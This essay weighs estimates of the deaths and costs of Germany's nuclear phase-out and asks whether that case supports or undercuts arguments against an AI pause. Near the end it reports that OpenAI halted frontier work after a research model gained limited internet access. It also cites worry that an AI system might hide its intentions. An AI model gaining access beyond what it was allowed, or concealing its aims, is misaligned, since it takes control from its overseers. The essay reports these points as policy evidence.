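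If they are right, the working paper's total should exclude climate damage, which lowers it from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. The 950 million tonnes in the WePlanet report would then mostly be emissions that moved to Germany from elsewhere in Europe. The offset may be incomplete, though, because the EU has cancelled surplus permits since 2023, and German plants may have used some that would otherwise have been cancelled.

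The cap does not cover sulphur dioxide or fine particles, and people downwind of a German coal plant gain nothing when a plant in another country burns less. A full count for Europe would still have to include the cleaner air near that other plant. Jarvis and colleagues leave this out, along with the pollution from generating Germany's extra electricity imports. The first omission overstates the harm from the phase-out and the second understates it, and nobody in this debate has measured the net effect.

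### Waste, repairs and new reactors

The Heinrich Böll Foundation expects the disposal of Germany's radioactive waste to cost about €170 billion by 2100, far more than the money set aside for it. Most of that waste already existed in 2011. The science journalist Jeanne Rubner, who argues against Kemfert in their debate, points out that Germany needs a repository in any case and could have handled the extra waste from longer operation. Only the cost of that extra waste counts as a saving from the phase-out. If ten more years of operation had raised the bill by a fifth, the phase-out would have saved €34 billion, or about €1.6 billion a year over 21 years. That is well above the $0.2 billion a year that Jarvis and colleagues allow for waste and accidents together, but below the €3 to €8 billion a year in their published paper.

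Older reactors also need repairs. *Impacts of German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a presentation from CGEMP, an energy research centre in Paris, allows €8.5 billion for these repairs and still puts the direct cost of the phase-out at €58 billion. That figure excludes deaths from air pollution.

The foundation's warning about war is harder to answer with these studies. The foundation cites missile strikes near nuclear plants in Ukraine and Iran, and a drone attack that damaged the shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor in February 2025. The accident statistics that Jarvis and colleagues used come almost entirely from peacetime, so they are of little use for judging the chance of an attack on a reactor. The studies do not estimate this risk.

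Much of the economic case against nuclear power concerns new reactors. In *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?*, Kleidon and Lesch (2024) cite the Flamanville reactor in France, whose cost rose from €3.3 billion to €23 billion. On their figures, a new reactor has fixed costs of €420 a year per kilowatt of capacity, mostly for construction, and variable costs of €13 per megawatt-hour. Its electricity costs about €61 per megawatt-hour if it runs all year, and about €150 if wind and solar power limit it to running 35% of the time.

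These are good reasons not to build a reactor, but Germany in 2011 was closing reactors it had already built, and closing them did not recover the construction costs. Kleidon and Lesch note that a longer working life makes a reactor's electricity cheaper on average. Their point about running time does apply to existing reactors, since a reactor that runs when there is plenty of wind and sun displaces little coal. In 2022 the demand left over after wind and solar ranged from 3.1 to 70.9 GW, so fossil plants still had to supply a lot of electricity for much of the year. The benefit of keeping old reactors would have shrunk as renewables grew.

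### Where the studies agree and clash

All these methods point to fossil fuels as a major replacement for the lost nuclear power, and those that estimate prices find an increase. The agreement on prices is more convincing because Kemfert, who supports the phase-out, reached the same conclusion as its critics.

The size of the effects is much less certain. The 3.9% rise in wholesale prices that Jarvis and colleagues estimate is close to the bottom of Traber and Kemfert's range and well below the 11% to 23% that Knopf and colleagues forecast. Imports help explain the gap, since they supplied about a fifth of the replacement power in the plant-level study and almost none in Knopf and colleagues' model. Imports also help explain why Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, who assume that German coal and gas plants replaced all the lost nuclear power, find more CO2 per unit lost.

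The studies differ most in how long they assume the reactors would otherwise have run. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues set no closing date, Jarvis and colleagues assume 2032 for the last reactor in their break-even calculation, and Knopf and colleagues use 2038. Measured against the timetable of the first exit, most of the costs in these studies come from Germany's original decision to give up nuclear power, made a decade before Fukushima.

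## Whether the comparison with AI holds

Critics of AI precaution draw two lessons from nuclear power, that too much caution leads to deaths and that temporary halts tend to last. Both are mainly arguments against an AI pause, meaning an agreed or imposed halt to the development of more capable AI systems. Most of these critics write about nuclear power in general, and only a few mention Germany.

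### Who cites Germany

*How Europe outsourced its future to fear* (2025), a newsletter essay, calls Germany's shutdown the "clearest example" of harm from delaying a technology that could reduce risk, and applies the lesson to AI. It puts the damage from extra air pollution at about 17 life-years per 100,000 people, or roughly 14,000 for the whole country. It also cites an estimate that zero-emission sources could have supplied 94% of Germany's electricity in 2024 instead of 61%. This estimate assumes the reactors would still have been running two years after the final deadline of the first exit.

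*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, cites the study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, including its figure of 1,100 deaths a year, but for a different purpose. It examines whether a society can turn down a valuable technology, and Germany is one of its examples.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen bases his argument on nuclear power in general. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reports the best-known line of his 2023 manifesto. When Pethokoukis asked him to defend it in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Andreessen replied that President Nixon wanted a thousand new nuclear plants by 1980 but also created a regulator that, by Andreessen's account, approved no new plant for forty years. Andreessen says millions of people die every year from the smoke of indoor fires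 because modern energy has not reached them. He argues that patients who die for lack of AI-developed medicine are just as real and as hard to see.

Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) makes a different point, which is that governments restricted civilian nuclear reactors while racing each other to build nuclear weapons. He expects them to treat AI the same way. He does not mention deaths from coal. One reader replied that Tabarrok would need to show that these failures are a better guide to AI policy than regulatory successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol.

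In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) say they think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and they understand why this makes people wary of early AI rules. But they point out that nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and they expect powerful AI to have military uses too. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now while building the expertise to regulate AI.

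Ulrik Horn complains that podcast guests use the nuclear example too loosely, as shorthand for "regulation killed it, so don't regulate AI". For AI to literally repeat nuclear power's history, rules would have to keep changing and stop training runs midway, until AI could no longer compete with human workers and the engineers who knew how to build it had left. Horn thinks slow vaccine development is a better example of regulation holding back progress. *The techno optimists fallacy* accepts that activists made nuclear power uneconomic in the United States but rejects sweeping conclusions about technology. Quiggin (2023), replying to Andreessen, points to solar power, which by then was adding about 400 gigawatts a year, almost as much as the world's entire nuclear capacity.

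Part of this dispute does not apply to the German case, because Germany closed reactors it had already built, which were cheap to run. For the same reason, the case is a poor match for an AI pause, which would stop new systems and leave existing ones running. America's failure to build new reactors is the closer parallel, but its costs are harder to measure.

### The break-even test for AI

The break-even test that Jarvis and colleagues applied to the German closures also works for AI. A precaution is worth its cost if that cost is less than the loss from the disaster multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI pause costs $2.2 trillion, about 2% of the world's yearly output, and that the disaster would kill all 8 billion people. At $1 million per life, well below the $7.9 million used in the German study, the loss is $8,000 trillion. The pause breaks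 even if it reduces the probability of disaster by 2.2 ÷ 8,000, or about 0.03 percentage points. Germany's closures needed a reduction of at least 9.5 percentage points to break even against an accident like Fukushima.

The size of the loss explains the gap. The same pause would cost more than a $750 billion disaster, so it would not be worthwhile even if the disaster were otherwise certain. If the pause cut the risk by one percentage point, it would be worth its cost only if the disaster would cost more than $220 trillion, about two years of world output. The German figures are therefore a poor guide to a pause meant to prevent human extinction, though they are more useful for judging one meant to prevent smaller accidents.

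The $2.2 trillion leaves out the people whom better AI might have saved. In the discussion under Tabarrok's post, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agreed on a simple way to count them. Before the Covid pandemic, about 0.7% of people died each year. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 56 million more deaths, and the pause would have to cut everyone's risk of death from AI by at least 0.7 percentage points to make up for them. This bar is 25 times the one in the first example. It is close to the highest possible, since it assumes AI would stop people dying as soon as it arrived. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the bar would fall to 0.07 points.

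Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed about whether a pause would meet the threshold. Kokotajlo expected that a one-year pause, at about the time AI reached human level, would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, which leaves little room for an improvement that large. He thought a pause could plausibly cut the risk by 0.7 percentage points but was sceptical of the explanations he had heard for how.

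The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this approach much further in a 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive. In his simplest model, which compares launching with never launching, these people should accept a more than 90% risk of catastrophe. Someone with 40 years left who might instead have 1,400 would gain years of life on average from any launch with better than a 3% chance of success. His fuller models include safety research that lowers the risk over time, and they give less weight to distant years. These changes can favour waiting longer.

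One critic objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that delaying superintelligence by 50 years might make sense if people could expect ageing to slow sharply within a few years.

The answer also depends on whether future generations count. Two decades earlier, Bostrom had concluded that under a utilitarian view that includes them, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The German dispute involves no disagreement on that scale, because nearly all the costs and benefits in the study fall on people alive now or born soon.

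The deaths also have different causes, since German coal plants put smoke into people's lungs, whereas people who die during an AI pause would die of diseases that the pause did not cause. Some participants in the debate about Bostrom's paper therefore say that a government that delays a cure fails to help patients but does not harm them. Barnett replies that someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint does harm the patient, and that a government that blocks research by force does the same. Readers who judge policies only by their results can ignore the distinction, but for those who think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, the German deaths are the stronger objection to precaution.

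### Two replies to the sum

The break-even test can justify almost any precaution when the potential loss is $8,000 trillion. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel tells regulators to avoid "Pascal's mugging". The name comes from a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. A large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile, however little the victim believes the stranger.

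A change of 0.03 points is much larger than the probabilities in that story, but nobody can measure it. If one official thinks a rule achieves it and another thinks the rule does nothing, they have no data to settle the disagreement. Winter and Bullock add that the calculation should also include enormous benefits, because AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

The other reply is that a pause may not reduce the risk at all. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that it would probably increase the risk. Safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on the strongest models, and a pause would confine them to older ones. Chips would keep improving. At the rate Belrose cites, the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause. Companies could train far stronger models as soon as the pause ended, with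 little time to find and correct faults. Belrose also expected research to move to countries with weaker rules. If she is right, the size of the possible loss cannot justify a pause, because a pause would make that loss more likely.

According to the working paper, imports replaced about a fifth of Germany's lost nuclear power. But closing Isar 2 ended the risk of a meltdown there, whatever neighbouring countries did with their own reactors. A dangerous AI system, by contrast, could do harm far from where its developers built it. If a national pause only moves AI development abroad, the country may lose jobs and influence and remain in almost as much danger.

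Jeffrey Heninger, the main author of the AI Impacts report, doubts that research would move so easily. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it seldom reappears in another country. He accepts that AI researchers can work remotely and that software is easy to copy. But at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work, so a pause would need the cooperation of relatively few of them.

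### Track records and substitutes

By 2011 Germany had been running nuclear power stations for about fifty years, and the world's accident record was long enough for Wheatley and colleagues to estimate the risk of another large accident. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI catastrophe. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts of the threat should start from zero, the rate at which humans have gone extinct so far, and that forecasts more than five years ahead are almost useless for policy. But nuclear power also started with a clean record, as every new technology does. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, mentions a related objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which is that AI has had no demonstration of what it can do comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

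The missing record also makes precautions harder to design. An interviewee in AEI's *Regulating AI* says guardrails work only if regulators know which harms to look for. They have a fair idea of a new medicine's possible harms because its makers have tested it. This is a good argument against detailed rules for unknown dangers, but it gives no reason to think the dangers are small.

Germany's planners could also have looked up the dangers of the alternative. The OECD holds that precaution about nuclear energy has to include the risks of whatever replaces it. In Germany the replacement was largely coal, and researchers had already estimated how many people coal smoke kills. If companies stop training more capable AI, people will go on using today's AI, other software and human labour. What people lose by not having more capable AI varies by task, and for most tasks nobody has measured it.

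Breast cancer screening is an exception, at least for AI that already exists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. If clinics withdrew the AI, screening would miss about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. We cannot tell from these results how many deaths the system prevents.

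Withdrawing an AI system already in use would be much like closing a working reactor if we know what would replace it and the loss has been measured. An AI pause would leave such a system in place. The argument from deaths attributed to Germany's phase-out therefore applies most directly to rules that would take useful AI out of service.

### Whether temporary halts last

Barnett made the second argument in a 2023 essay. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. They might pass an open-ended ban, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything, as he thinks happened to American nuclear power. They might also extend a halt meant to be short, and his example is Germany's three-month moratorium of 2011.

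He gives three reasons why an AI pause might last. Companies could not prove that a system was safe if the main worry was that it might hide its intentions. A longer pause would mean a larger sudden jump in capability when it ended, so governments would hesitate to end it. And people with other motives, such as fear for their jobs, might want the pause to continue.

The last reason fits Germany best, since parliament ordered the closures even though the Reactor Safety Commission had not called for immediate ones. Commercial interests did not prevent this, although by one estimate the power companies had stood to make an extra €73 billion in profit from the 2010 extension.

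Barnett also lists halts that ended. In the table, the first five rows are his examples.

| Halt | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | Treaty ban in 1963 |
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Lifted |
| Genetic screening in the US (partial), 2013 | Lifted |
| Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Lifted |
| Human cloning and inheritable gene editing, various countries | Still in force |
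| Japan's reactors, after Fukushima | Some restarted |
| Two Anthropic models, 12 June 2026 | Restored on 1 July |
| OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September 2026 | Work resumed on 1 October |

Even the first row's support for his argument is doubtful. The most powerful bomb ever tested exploded in 1961, so the testing moratorium had broken down before the treaty replaced it.

Japan is the most useful comparison, because it responded to the same accident. It stopped all its reactors, and many stood idle for years. Neidell and colleagues link the shutdown to extra deaths in cold weather. But AI Impacts notes that Japan later restarted some of the reactors. Sequoyah, one of the two plants the Tennessee Valley Authority shut in 1985, also restarted after about three years. A long halt can end if the government still wants the technology, but by 2011 most German politicians did not want nuclear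 power.

The two AI halts of 2026 were much shorter. The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026).

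These halts disprove only the claim that every halt becomes permanent. Each affected a single company that had strong commercial reasons to resume, and no legislature had to vote to end it. Some restrictions also outlasted the halts. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and Lawfare's analysis describes the government's new powers over model releases as a licensing system in practice. These restrictions are closer to Barnett's worry about strict regulation than to his worry about endless pauses.

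AI would be easier to restart than German nuclear power in one respect, because a company can store a model and switch it back on, whereas Germany is dismantling its reactors. A pause in AI development that lasted many years would be harder to reverse, because the researchers would have found other work.

### Nuclear power as proof that a pause is possible

AI Impacts reads the same history as evidence that AI is not inevitable. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Of the reactors begun since 1978, the country has completed only two, both in Georgia. Italy closed all its reactors by 1990 after a referendum, and in 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. But AI Impacts also estimates that America's nuclear rules cause thousands or tens of thousands of deaths a year.

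Heninger uses these cases to answer Barnett, who argued that holding AI back for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because training a given model keeps getting cheaper. Heninger replies that ordinary regulation stopped American reactor building for decades while the rest of the economy grew. His examples cover about fifty years, and he admits that they are much weaker evidence for a longer pause. They also concern reactors, which are large, expensive and easy to find. So are the data centres that train the strongest models today, but that may change if training gets cheap enough.

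If Barnett is right that pauses tend to last, a short pause would lose more lives to delay than its planned length suggests. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a one-year AI pause has a 20% chance of lasting ten years. Its expected length is then 2.8 years, and on the count of lives that Barnett and Kokotajlo agreed on, it must cut the risk by about 2 percentage points instead of 0.7 to break even. But Kokotajlo guesses that one year would bring about half the benefit of ten, so the chance of a longer pause raises the expected benefit by only 20% while nearly tripling the expected number of lives lost to delay.
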